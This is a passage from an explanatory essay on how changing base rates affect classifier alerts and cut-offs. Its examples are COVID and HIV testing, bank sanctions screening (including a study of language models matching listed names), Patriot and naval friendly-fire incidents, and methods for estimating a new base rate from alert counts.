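An ordinary trial would not detect the difference between 3 and 10 false positives per 10,000 tests, but at a prevalence of 0.1% that difference determines whether most positives are true or false.

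Confirmatory testing also becomes much more useful as the disease becomes rarer. England would need about 35 PCR tests to release one person from unnecessary isolation at 2% prevalence, but fewer than three at 0.1%. Both figures assume that the initial test has 50% sensitivity and that PCR is always right.

Prevalence wasn't the only reason for the switches. Laboratories were under most pressure when infections were high, and UKHSA's *5 things to know about recent changes to testing* (2022) mentions the very high demand for tests. Restoring PCR in March 2021 also gave scientists samples to check for new variants. It is hard to tell how much each reason contributed, since they all favoured the same switches.

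The 2022 exceptions fit the earlier cost rule. People still needed a PCR test if they were claiming a £500 support payment or might qualify for new COVID-19 treatments. In these cases, a false positive could lead to a wrongful payment or an unneeded drug as well as a week at home.

England acted on a positive test before confirming it, whereas WHO wants confirmation before treatment. In 2021, a person with a positive rapid test had to isolate immediately, along with their household, and contact tracing began. A negative PCR test taken within two days stopped the tracing automatically. Waiting for the PCR result would have given an infectious person time to infect others, and a mistaken isolation was easy to end after a day or two.

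### When a further test is the right response

Neither authority changed the cut-off of any test. A stricter cut-off requires stronger evidence from the same test, which is why the detector in the earlier example lost more than half its sensitivity after a tenfold fall in the base rate. In WHO's model, the third HIV test adds new evidence, which makes up for a nearly fiftyfold fall in the prior odds and lowers sensitivity only from 99.0% to 98.8%.

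Adding a test works only if its errors differ from those of the tests already used. Rescanning the airport's look-alike parcels with the same detector would flag them again, but opening them would show what they contain. WHO's model also assumes that each test's error rates stay constant as prevalence falls, but the spectrum effect can change them.

Confirming positive results also does not catch the infections that the first test misses. With 50% sensitivity and 2% prevalence, the rapid test would miss 1,000 infected people in every 100,000 tested, and their negative results would not lead to a confirmatory PCR. When the danger comes from a rising base rate among cleared cases, the extra test has to go to those cases instead, and they usually far outnumber the positives.

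Both authorities had good information and enough time. African governments had national surveys and clinic records, and England had mass testing and separate surveillance programmes. The second English pause took effect six days after the announcement. Changing an HIV testing strategy takes much longer, because a country must choose and buy a new product, verify the combination, retrain staff and redesign its registers.

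The old HIV rule also worked only if countries applied it. In 2018, Fonner and colleagues found that 47 of 79 countries with a prevalence below 5% were not following WHO's testing strategy. In 35 of them, the main problem was that two reactive tests were enough for a diagnosis. If every country uses three tests, no one has to notice when prevalence crosses the threshold. This solution was practical for WHO because the third test adds little to the cost and a patient with an unclear result can usually come back in two weeks.

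## Sanctions screening: lists that change overnight

A bank that screens payments against sanctions lists can face a new base rate overnight, because governments decide who counts as a target. African health ministries had years to notice that HIV was becoming rarer among the people they tested. On 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union sanctioned hundreds of members of the Russian parliament. By the Council of the European Union's count, EU sanctions over Ukraine covered 193 people on 21 February, 555 on 23 February and 862 on 9 March.

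Banks at least know the date of such a shift, but they don't know in advance how many of their payments involve the newly listed people or how many involve someone with a similar name.

### From a name to an alert

Names in payment messages often contain misspellings, initials, abbreviations or a different word order, so banks can't rely on exact matches. Their software uses fuzzy matching, which compares two pieces of text and gives them a similarity score, usually from 0 to 100. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, describe the common methods. The simplest, Levenshtein or edit distance, counts the characters somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Dividing that count by the length of the longer name gives a score:

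score = 100 × (1 − edits / length of the longer name)

Two of their example variants of "NPC International" show how badly this can fail. "NVC International", meant to be a different company, differs by one edit in 17 characters and scores 94. "N.P.C. Int'l", the same company, differs by 12 edits and scores 29. Expanding the abbreviation and removing the full stops before scoring would raise the true match to 100, but the false match would still score 94.

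Other methods give more weight to the start of a name, sort its words alphabetically or compare how names sound. The public search tool of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) compares both how names sound and how they are spelled. OFAC explains that a score of 100 means an exact match, but this match is only in spelling. If a bank's customers pay 200 different people called Ivan Petrov equally often, and one of them is under sanctions, only one in 200 of the payments that score 100 goes to the sanctioned man.

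The bank also chooses a cut-off, the lowest score that triggers an alert. The European Union's impact assessment for its law on instant payments gives matches of 85% or 95% as examples of what screening tools flag. OFAC (2014) declines to recommend a figure and tells users of its search tool to choose their own based on their assessment of the risks.

After an alert, the bank normally holds the payment while an employee compares the payer or payee with the rest of the list entry, such as the address and aliases. The employee then releases the payment, rejects it and returns the money, or freezes the money. Holding the payment only defers the decision, so it requires only a small probability of a true match, while freezing requires a much larger one. The software's cut-off therefore sets the lower edge of the review band, and the employee decides which matches are above the upper edge.

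### Three changes in one update

A new list can change how many of the bank's customers and payees are true matches, how many innocent people have a name like a listed one, and how much harm a missed match does. These changes call for different responses.

When an existing customer is added to a sanctions list, the bank's base rate of true matches rises overnight, though only the customer's label has changed. A bank with no connection to the newly listed people still has no true matches among them.

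The second raises the false-positive rate, because the software compares each name with every entry. Suppose an innocent name has a chance q of scoring above the cut-off against any one entry, and the list has N entries. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

F = 1 − (1 − q)^N

With a q of one in a million, F is about 1% for 10,000 entries and about 4% for 40,000. Real updates have more uneven effects. A few hundred new Russian names make little difference to a bank whose customers mostly pay people with Portuguese names, but they can multiply the alerts at a bank with many Russian-speaking customers.

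The third change affects the cost ratio. A payment that was legal on Tuesday may be a serious breach on Thursday, and governments may care more about enforcing the newest sanctions than the oldest.

Under the rule of least expected cost, the required likelihood ratio falls to about a quarter of its previous value if either the base rate or the cost of a miss rises fourfold. More look-alikes raise the required ratio, as with the airport's parcels. If true matches and look-alikes both become four times as common, the two effects cancel and the old cut-off remains right, but staff have four times as many alerts to review.

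### Why nearly every alert is false

Suppose a bank screens a million payments, of which 20 involve a listed party. Its software catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The table shows what happens when a list update quadruples the number of true matches, the false-positive rate or both.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Missed | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
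| Before the update | 19 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.19% |
| Four times as many true matches | 76 | 9,999 | 4 | 0.75% |
| Four times the false-positive rate | 19 | 39,999 | 1 | 0.05% |
| Both | 76 | 39,997 | 4 | 0.19% |

So before the update, 99.8% of the alerts are false, even though the software correctly clears 99% of innocent payments. Payment firms also gave the European Commission a figure of 99.8% for the impact assessment, as an upper estimate of the share of flagged transactions that turn out to be innocent. That figure is self-reported, but it is plausible for targets this rare and doesn't by itself show that the firms' software is poor.

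When true matches quadruple, total alerts rise only from 10,019 to 10,075. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 100, so an operator has to detect the increase from the matches that reviewers confirm.

A PPV this low can still be acceptable because an alert first triggers a review. Before the update, the bank holds about 530 payments for each true match, which is worthwhile on average if letting a payment through to a listed party is more than 530 times as bad as holding and checking one payment. When only the look-alikes increase, the figure rises to about 2,100.

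### Language models against fuzzy matching

Allen and Hatfield, of the Federal Reserve Board, tested whether language models could tell true matches from look-alikes better than fuzzy matching does. They took 260 organisation names and 429 addresses from OFAC's lists as of March 2025 and paired each with an identical copy, a plausible variant of the same name or address, a similar one that should not match, and an unrelated one. They used GPT-4o to help write the variants, which they then reviewed. The test had 2,756 pairs, half of them true matches.

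Four larger models and four smaller ones from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon scored every pair from 0 to 100. Averaged over cut-offs from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true matches. The smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives and also found 11% more true matches. On the raw text, the models found 40% more matches than the average fuzzy method. Part of that gain came from recognising abbreviations, and cleaning up punctuation and abbreviations first reduced it to about 17%, though the advantage in false positives remained.

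The half-and-half mix makes the test's precision a poor guide to live traffic. With 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, 99% of the software's alerts would be correct on such a test, but only 0.19% would be in the payment stream above. If the 92% cut carried over to that stream, false alerts would fall from 10,000 to 800. Even if the model also caught all 20 listed parties, only 2.4% of its alerts would be true. Still, about 9,200 fewer innocent payments would be held, which seems a better reason to use the models than any precision figure from the test.

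The cut is less certain to carry over to the lists that grew in 2022. Allen and Hatfield left out the names of individuals because different transliterations are hard to compare. The names and addresses they used came from ten countries whose main languages use the Roman alphabet, whereas the most common original languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. Better text matching also cannot separate two people with identical names, so the bank needs a date of birth or some other fact to tell them apart.

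The models' scores clustered near 0 and 100, so the results hardly depended on the cut-off. A badly chosen cut-off therefore does less harm, but adjusting it also does little to help the operator respond when the base rate or the severity of a miss changes.

Speed is another constraint. The larger models took 0.45 seconds per pair on average, so comparing one name with 10,000 entries in sequence would take 75 minutes. Allen and Hatfield propose a cascade in which exact and fuzzy matching settle the easy pairs and a language model compares only those with a fuzzy score between 45 and 98. This cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy on their test. They chose the two limits from test results, so a bank would have to choose its own using data that resemble its payments.

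### When there is no time to hold a payment

An instant payment in euros must reach the payee within ten seconds. Once it has, the payer's bank can rarely get it back. According to the impact assessment, payment firms have no legal duty to stop, cancel or reverse a transfer that the payer ordered. A refund is a new payment that the payee has to make, and a sanctioned payee has little reason to make it.

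A hold is easy to lift, but an innocent person may miss a rent payment in the meantime. For ordinary transfers, a short hold usually keeps such harm small and gives staff time to check, so the case for waiting is strong.

Ten seconds is too short for a manual check, so European firms rejected the instant payments that their software flagged. Eleven firms told the Commission that they had rejected between 0.4% and 9.4% of cross-border instant payments over a year, with an average of 3.5%. For ordinary transfers, the share was close to zero. At the average rate, the roughly 15 million cross-border instant payments in 2020 would mean about 525,000 rejections a year, nearly all of them mistakes. The payer could often resend the money as an ordinary transfer, so most of these errors were reversible, but they made the service unreliable.

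US and European authorities have responded differently. In 2022, OFAC encouraged payment systems to let banks take a suspicious payment out of the automated process and investigate it, which lets banks defer a decision again but slows the payment. OFAC also lets banks decide, based on their own risks, whether and how to screen instant payments. It considers purely domestic payments less risky because US banks already screen their customers. It also considers payments that fit a customer's vetted history less risky than unusual ones. In effect, OFAC is telling banks to use different prior odds for different kinds of payment.

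The European Union's Instant Payments Regulation moves the sanctions check ahead of the payment. Since 9 January 2025, firms that offer instant euro transfers have had to check all their customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists immediately after any new or amended listing takes effect, and at least once every calendar day. During a transfer, neither the payer's firm nor the payee's may check the two parties against those lists again. Firms may still act on other lists, such as national or US ones, and on anti-money-laundering rules.

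This gives reviewers more time and usually better evidence, since a bank knows more about its own customer than a payment message shows. It also stops the same false alert from recurring. A customer who shares a listed name and makes 200 payments a year could cause 200 alerts under the old system. With the new one, the bank can investigate once and keep the answer until the list or the customer's details change.

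Each bank now depends on the others' screening, which weakens protection. Previously both banks screened both names. If each missed 5% of listed payees and their errors were independent, only 0.25% would get past both. Now only the payee's bank screens the payee, so 5% would get through, and repeating the same check every day is likely to repeat the same misses. The loss is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because banks use similar software and would often have missed the same names. A bank that is slow to apply an update also lets a newly listed customer send money that arrives in ten seconds.

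The Commission must report by October 2028 on how well the customer checks prevent needless disruption. Firms must also report each year the share of payments they reject because of these sanctions, though regulators postponed the first harmonised reports by a year, according to Vixio's *EBA Delays Instant Payments Reporting Enforcement Until 2026* (2025). These figures can show whether wrongful rejections have fallen, but not how many listed customers the banks have failed to recognise.

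### Penalties for misses that nobody saw

Civil liability for sanctions breaches is strict in the United States and, since June 2022, in the United Kingdom, so a firm can be penalized even if it didn't know it was dealing with a listed party. The quality of a firm's matching can also matter. The commentary *OFAC Lists FAQ 892* cites a case in which MoneyGram processed transactions for sanctioned people in federal prisons, partly because of failures in its fuzzy matching, and another in which OFAC treated Payoneer's "weak algorithms" as an aggravating factor. Under the EU's regulation, the maximum fine for a company that fails to carry out the required customer checks must be at least 10% of its annual turnover.

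Authorities penalise a bank for the misses they discover, but its customers bear much of the harm from false alerts. Suppose a payment to a listed party costs the bank €100,000 in expected penalties, equal to the harm to the public. A hold costs the bank €10 in staff time and causes an innocent customer €90 worth of trouble. The bank will hold any payment with more than a 0.01% chance of being a true match. If it counted the customer's loss too, it would require about 0.1%. Even penalties that correctly reflect the harm of a miss therefore push cut-offs down, and a bank worried about its reputation may go lower still. The extra alerts also take up reviewers' time and may make them less careful.

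The bank mainly learns whether a payment involves a listed party when it flags that payment. If reviewers confirm 19 true matches per million payments, the base rate could be 20 per million, with software that catches 95% of listed parties, or 38 per million, with software that catches half. If confirmed matches fall after an update, listed people may have left, or they may have started using relatives' names and new companies.

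Misses may come to light only years later. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2022) describes OFAC's settlement with Tango Card, which sent 27,720 gift and debit cards worth $386,828 in breach of sanctions between 2016 and 2021. That failure concerned recipients' locations rather than their names, but it shows how long a screening gap can last without producing an alert.

### Testing a new list

Supervisors are stricter about the timing of checks than about their accuracy. The EU's regulation requires customers to be checked again after every change to the asset-freeze lists, but sets no cut-off or minimum detection rate. OFAC counts testing and auditing among the five essential parts of a compliance programme, but doesn't prescribe a particular test for each update. New York State's financial regulator is more specific, requiring the banks it supervises to test their filtering software before and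 after introducing it, and to keep analysing whether the lists and cut-offs still suit their risks.

A bank can estimate the new false-positive rate within hours by running last month's payments against the new list. Nearly every flag is false, so the share of payments flagged is a good estimate. To measure sensitivity, the bank has to plant altered versions of the new names among test payments, which covers only the disguises the testers think of. Neither test measures the base rate. Reviewing the flagged customers gives a minimum for it, but the bank can't tell how much higher the true rate is without also investigating some of the customers its software cleared.

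## Combat identification: rare enemies among many friendly aircraft

Combat identification is the military term for telling friend from enemy. When an unknown object approaches, an air-defence crew may have only a minute or two to decide whether to fire, and they cannot undo either kind of mistake. Firing at a friendly aircraft can kill the people aboard, while holding fire against a real missile can kill the people the crew is there to protect. Armed forces call an attack on their own side "fratricide" or "friendly fire".

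### How a crew classifies a track

A radar combines repeated echoes from one object into a track, a running record of its position, height, speed and direction. The flight profile is the first clue to what the object is. A ballistic missile comes down steeply and very fast. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, heads straight for the radar that is tracking it. But a jet that dives or flies directly towards a battery can look like a missile for a while.

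The crew can also query the object with an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a coded radio signal. A transponder on a friendly aircraft replies with its own code. Commanders add procedures, such as requiring friendly aircraft to fly home through set corridors. Other radars on land, at sea and in the air can share their information on the same track over data links.

A correct IFF reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy can't easily imitate an encrypted code. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Suppose enemies never reply, and a fraction f of friendly aircraft also fail to reply because of a broken transponder, a wrong code or a faulty interrogator. The likelihood ratio of a missing reply is then 1/f. The last two columns of the table give the chance that an aircraft that doesn't reply is hostile.

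| Friendly aircraft that fail to reply | Likelihood ratio of silence | One enemy per 100 friendly aircraft | One enemy per 4,000 friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 10 | 9% | 0.25% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 3% | 0.08% |

An Army briefing on the 2003 invasion of Iraq found that electronic identification had "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*. In earlier tests and exercises, queries from too many radars had overloaded the transponders. If that also happens in war, f rises as friendly traffic grows, so a missing reply is the weakest evidence of an enemy when enemies make up the smallest share of tracks.

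Querying an aircraft again hardly helps if its transponder is broken, because every failure to reply then has the same cause. Friendly aircraft can also fail procedural checks, such as whether they are flying in the assigned corridor. According to Government Executive, a British jet shot down in 2003 had reportedly missed the corridor for friendly aircraft and carried a beacon that couldn't communicate with the air-defence system. A damaged aircraft may well fail both the transponder and corridor checks, and an air-defence crew that treats them as independent evidence counts the same fault twice.

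### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The US Army originally intended its Patriot missile system to shoot down aircraft, but has used it mainly against ballistic missiles since the 1991 Gulf War. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq in a classified report and published a summary. The coalition deployed about 60 Patriot fire units to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

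Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending, and Patriot batteries engaged all nine. The Board counts eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Patriots also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people. In the Army Research Laboratory report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) explains that one battery's system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and another's classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Government Executive describes a Patriot that targeted an F-16 after being left on automatic while its crew took cover. Both accounts could describe the same incident if the F-16 pilot fired in response.

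Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Fratricides therefore made up 18% of engagements, for a PPV of 82%. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval for the fratricide share runs from about 2% to 52%.

The Board notes that these nine missiles appeared among some 41,000 coalition flights over 30 days, a ratio it gives as 4,000 to 1, though the exact figure is nearer 4,600 to 1. Yet the batteries ran largely on automatic, and the Army had trained their operators to trust the software. The Board considers this design necessary for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq.

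### How small an error rate produces two shootdowns

If each of 60 fire units had one chance to misjudge each of 41,000 flights, there were 2.46 million chances. Two shootdowns then correspond to one wrongful engagement per 1.2 million chances, or a specificity of 99.99992%. Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and they would be consistent with anything from one in 340,000 to one in 10 million.

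The Board says only that possible observations were "in the millions". The real number may have been lower, because no battery could see the whole theatre. If an average of five batteries saw each flight, the rate per observation was about one in 100,000. The rate per flight, which doesn't depend on the number of batteries, was one in 20,500.

No realistic test could have established in advance how often the system would wrongly engage friendly aircraft. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1.2 million, testers would need about 3.7 million observations of friendly aircraft without a wrongful engagement.

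However, Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before the war had already revealed misclassified tracks. In a test with 1,000 friendly passes, an error rate of one in 1.2 million would produce a mistake less than 0.1% of the time. So the software probably misclassified aircraft far more often than it shot them down, and IFF, procedures or the crews stopped most of the errors. (The test conditions may also have been harder than those in Iraq.)

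The 4,000-to-1 ratio explains why the share of fratricides was so high, but not how many occurred. That number depended on how many friendly aircraft were flying and how often the system misjudged them. Had Iraq fired 900 missiles, with the same friendly flights and the same error rate, the Patriots would still have shot down about two friendly aircraft. The share of fratricides would have been 0.2% instead of 18%, and the automatic protocol might have looked successful. With a tenth of the friendly flights, the expected number of friendly aircraft shot down would have been 0.2.

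### Other explanations in the same reports

The Board mentions the ratio under only one of its three explanations, the mismatch between Patriot's operating protocol and the conditions in Iraq. It lists IFF failure first. The encrypted system, called Mode IV, "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. This failure removed an important protection for friendly aircraft, but it can't be the whole cause of the shootdowns. A 10% failure rate would have left 4,100 flights without a reply, but Patriots shot down only two aircraft. A shootdown also required the system to mistake the aircraft for a missile, with nobody able to stop the engagement in time.

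The battery's isolation helps explain why nobody corrected the classification error. Commanders tended to assume that Patriot batteries, warships and radar aircraft routinely exchanged and matched their tracks. The Board found that the necessary links and software didn't exist, and that a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak connection to its own battalion headquarters. Another radar that had followed the Tornado for longer might have shown that it was an aircraft. But the lack of better links doesn't explain what caused the error in the first place.

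Hawley concentrates on automation and training. Operators' training and procedures never covered the misclassifications found in tests, and the developers didn't fully address them in software upgrades. He summarises Patriot's culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Army investigators criticised training that relied on rote drills, and units often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to the briefing described by Government Executive, crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

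This account explains why crews accepted a wrong label, and it overlaps with the base-rate explanation. Trusting the software is sensible when most objects it labels as missiles are missiles. Crews had trained mainly for that situation, but in this war almost everything on their screens was friendly. Isolated batteries and faulty IFF would have been dangerous at any ratio of enemy to friendly objects, but the low ratio made the protocol wrong for this war, even if it might have been right for one with many enemy missiles.

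The recommendations address all of these causes. The Board wanted the military to repair Mode IV, create safe return corridors, improve track sharing and give operators more control over engagements. Hawley's team made similar recommendations about control and also called for more expert crews. Hawley quotes the Board's report, which recommends training with "unbriefed surprises".

More human control was feasible because enemies were so rare. The whole US force had eleven engagements in 30 days, about one every three days, so the number of decisions would not have overwhelmed anyone. The number might be overwhelming in a heavy attack, and even a single decision can allow too little time for a person to check it properly.

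### What holding fire can cost

In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile because of a timing error in its software. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. If every missed missile killed 28 people and every mistaken engagement of a friendly aircraft killed its crew of two, firing would minimize expected deaths whenever a track had more than a 2/30, or about 7%, chance of being a missile.

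With one enemy per 100 friendly aircraft and a 10% IFF failure rate, the table gives a 9% chance that an aircraft that doesn't reply is an enemy, so a missing reply alone would pass that threshold. With one enemy per 4,000, the chance is 0.25%, and other evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 29 to justify firing.

Dhahran was an unusually deadly strike, so the threshold for firing should normally be higher than one based on its death toll. Even so, the Patriots saved lives overall in 2003 if the nine missiles they intercepted would together have killed more than three people. Hawley's view that the fratricide rate is unacceptable is consistent with this, because the nine correct engagements justify having the system but don't justify the two mistaken ones, each of which needed enough evidence of its own.

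Two naval incidents show how an error in one direction can affect the next decision. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Iraqi aircraft regularly flew over the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, but had not been attacking American warships. The Stark's crew had tracked the jet and warned it by radio, but did not fire. The Navy relieved the captain of command, and new rules of engagement made it clearer that captains need not wait for an attack before defending their ships.

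On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military jets. The crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus carrying 290 people, all of whom died. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian IFF code, but crew members reported that it was descending and that they had seen a military code. Like a missing IFF reply, the aircraft's failure to answer radio warnings was weak evidence that it was hostile, because an airliner's pilots might not hear the warnings or realise that they were meant for them.

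The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the track. The attack on the Stark and the new rules very likely made him readier to shoot, but nobody can separate their influence from that of the gunfight and the warnings about Iranian F-14s.

The Stark attack showed later crews how quickly a routine flight could become an attack, and that an Iraqi pilot might fire on an American ship. It gave them little information about how many aircraft leaving an Iranian airport were hostile. The harm done by a hit was also largely foreseeable, so the attack gave little reason to change how they weighed a missed attack against a mistaken shootdown. Counting lives alone, a captain choosing between losing 37 sailors and killing 290 passengers should fire only if the aircraft is more than about 89% likely to be hostile. If a hit would kill all of the roughly 400 people on a cruiser,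 the threshold falls to about 42%.

A captain's own crew is among those who die if he wrongly holds fire, whereas a wrongful shot kills strangers. Feedback is also uneven, because everyone in the Navy heard about the Stark, but no one holds an inquiry when a captain correctly lets an airliner pass. After a disaster like the Vincennes, uneven feedback can instead bias captains toward holding fire.

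Time limits how much a crew can learn before deciding whether to fire. An anti-ship missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears over the horizon 27 kilometres away arrives in 90 seconds. If intercepting it takes 30 seconds, the crew has a minute to question the object again, call it by radio and consult another ship. After that, holding fire is as irreversible as shooting, so the earlier argument for waiting applies only within that minute. The crew can also use the minute to prepare jammers, decoys and short-range guns, all of which it can stand down again. The Stark's short-range gun and decoy launchers were not ready.

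### Shootdowns since 2024

At about 11:30 p.m. GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s from the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew escaped serious injury, and the other narrowly missed a second jet. In *Five minutes of chaos*, Seck (2025) reports that a Navy investigation found the incident entirely avoidable.

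TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the carrier group had entered the Red Sea only seven days before the shootdown. The group had launched its first strike on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement attacking ships there, just hours before it. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles earlier than the Gettysburg's crew expected, and the crew mistook the friendly jet for one of the missiles.

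An attack like this can raise the base rate sharply for a few minutes. The rate falls again once the last weapon is down, but the crew may not know that the attack is over, and the carrier's own jets still have to return. An average over a whole deployment, like the 4,000-to-1 ratio for Iraq, does not show these changes.

In its summary, reprinted by SeaWaves, the Navy blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (people speaking up firmly when a decision looks wrong) on the cruiser. Seck also describes unaddressed IFF faults and a degraded data link. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and that the people on watch didn't know which identification functions were working. A crew in that position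 can't weigh a missing reply correctly. If it believes 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply when the true figure is 30%, it overstates the evidence that the aircraft is hostile thirtyfold.

Much less is certain about the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, two days into the US war with Iran. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, says that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot them down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still lists the jets as destroyed by friendly fire and gives no cause for the mistake.

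In March 2026, TWZ relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on three unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait. TWZ could not confirm the report. If the account is right, one pilot's mistake, or a few closely linked ones, caused the loss of all three jets, and a formula that treats errors as independent would badly understate the chance of that happening.

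In June, Iranian pilots said on state television that their raid on a US base in Kuwait with two F-5 fighters had caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). They have an obvious interest in taking credit, but if Iranian fighters did enter Kuwait around that time, a fighter-like track there was no longer almost certain to be friendly. That still wouldn't have justified firing on one without further evidence. A former pilot quoted by The Sunday Guardian said that even if the F-15s had their transponders off, "that's not a basis to engage those aircraft".

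The latest loss was on 4 December 2026, when an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later the US military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, after several Iranian drone and missile threats to ships and US forces. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) notes that the military did not make clear whether anything hit the jet. The Pentagon announced that "incorrect targeting" would replace "friendly fire" as its term for attacks on US or allied forces by their own side.

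Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that the assessment is preliminary and a full investigation is under way. The military has not said what the other crew thought it was aiming at or whether IFF was working. To judge how much the base rate mattered, investigators would also need to know how many friendly and hostile aircraft, drones and missiles were in the area in the minutes before the mistake.

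## Measuring the new base rate while the system is running

Every correction so far needs the current base rate, which operators can rarely observe directly. If the test's error rates still hold, operators can work out the base rate from the alerts alone. But they need to collect enough cases first, and the system keeps acting on those cases in the meantime.

### From the alert rate to the base rate

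The alert rate a is the share of all cases that the system flags, counting both targets and non-targets:

a = πS + (1 − π)F

Solving for the base rate gives

π = (a − F) / (S − F)

A system with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flags 9.9% of cases when the base rate is 10%. If the alert rate then falls to 1.89%, the formula gives a new base rate of (1.89 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 1%. Alerts have fallen about fivefold but the base rate has fallen tenfold, because the number of false alerts hardly changed.

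The formula assumes that S and F still have the values measured in the test, but they often change when the case mix shifts. When targets are rare, even a small error in F can make the estimate badly wrong. The table shows what an operator would calculate by assuming F is 1% when it is really 2%.

| True base rate | Alert rate if F is 1% | Estimated base rate | Alert rate if F is 2% | Estimated base rate |
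|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 10% | 10.8% | 11.0% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 1% | 2.88% | 2.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 0.1% | 2.09% | 1.2% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.01% | 2.01% | 1.1% |

With the wrong F, the estimate can't fall below 1.1% even if there are no targets. At a true base rate of 0.1%, the operator would calculate that 53% of alerts are real, when only 4% are. An error in the other direction is easier to spot because it can make the estimate negative. If F were really 0.5%, the estimate at the same base rate would be −0.5%.

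The estimate also has sampling error. At a base rate of 1%, the 95% margin is nearly ±1 percentage point after 1,000 cases and ±0.3 percentage points after 10,000. Measuring a base rate of 0.1% to within half its value takes about 210,000 cases. The operator would also need to know F to within about 0.045 percentage points, which requires a test with roughly 190,000 non-targets.

Using more cases also means relying on older ones. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out this trade-off for sliding-window estimates in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. If the base rate suddenly falls from 10% to 1%, an estimate from the last 10,000 cases will still be about 9.1% after 1,000 new cases.

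### More than two classes

Lipton and colleagues generalise the formula to any number of classes and call it black box shift estimation, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. For each pair of classes, the developers measure how often the classifier gives label i to a case that really belongs to class j. These shares form a table called the confusion matrix. If c_ij is the entry for labels i and j, and π_j is the unknown new share of class j, then

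share of cases labelled i = c_i1 π_1 + c_i2 π_2 + … + c_ik π_k

Each label gives one such equation, so the operator can solve k equations for the k unknown shares. With two classes, this reduces to the alert-rate formula. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a version of the estimator in 1966.

The method works only if each class looks the same as before, every class that occurs in operation also appears in the labelled data, and the equations have a unique solution. For two classes, the last condition means that S and F must differ, because if the system flags both kinds of case equally often, the share of cases it flags does not change with the mix.

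Lipton and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. The bound shrinks as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow, but it becomes large when the classifier confuses some classes or when one class is scarce in the labelled data. They therefore recommend collecting equal numbers of each class for the test, if the developers can choose. The solution can be negative for rare classes, and Lipton and colleagues replace negative values with zero when they retrain a classifier. An operator should be careful about doing the same, because an estimate of zero would mean that every alert is false.

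### Estimating from graded scores

Counting alerts discards information, because a score just above the cut-off counts as much as one far above it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the classifier's probabilities instead. Their method applies expectation-maximization (EM), a general technique for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the class of each new case.

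Let π₀ be the base rate in the training data and p the probability that the classifier gives to a case. If the new base rate is π, the corrected probability is

p′ = p(π/π₀) / [p(π/π₀) + (1 − p)(1 − π)/(1 − π₀)]

This is Elkan's correction again, written with probabilities instead of odds. EM applies it repeatedly to find π:

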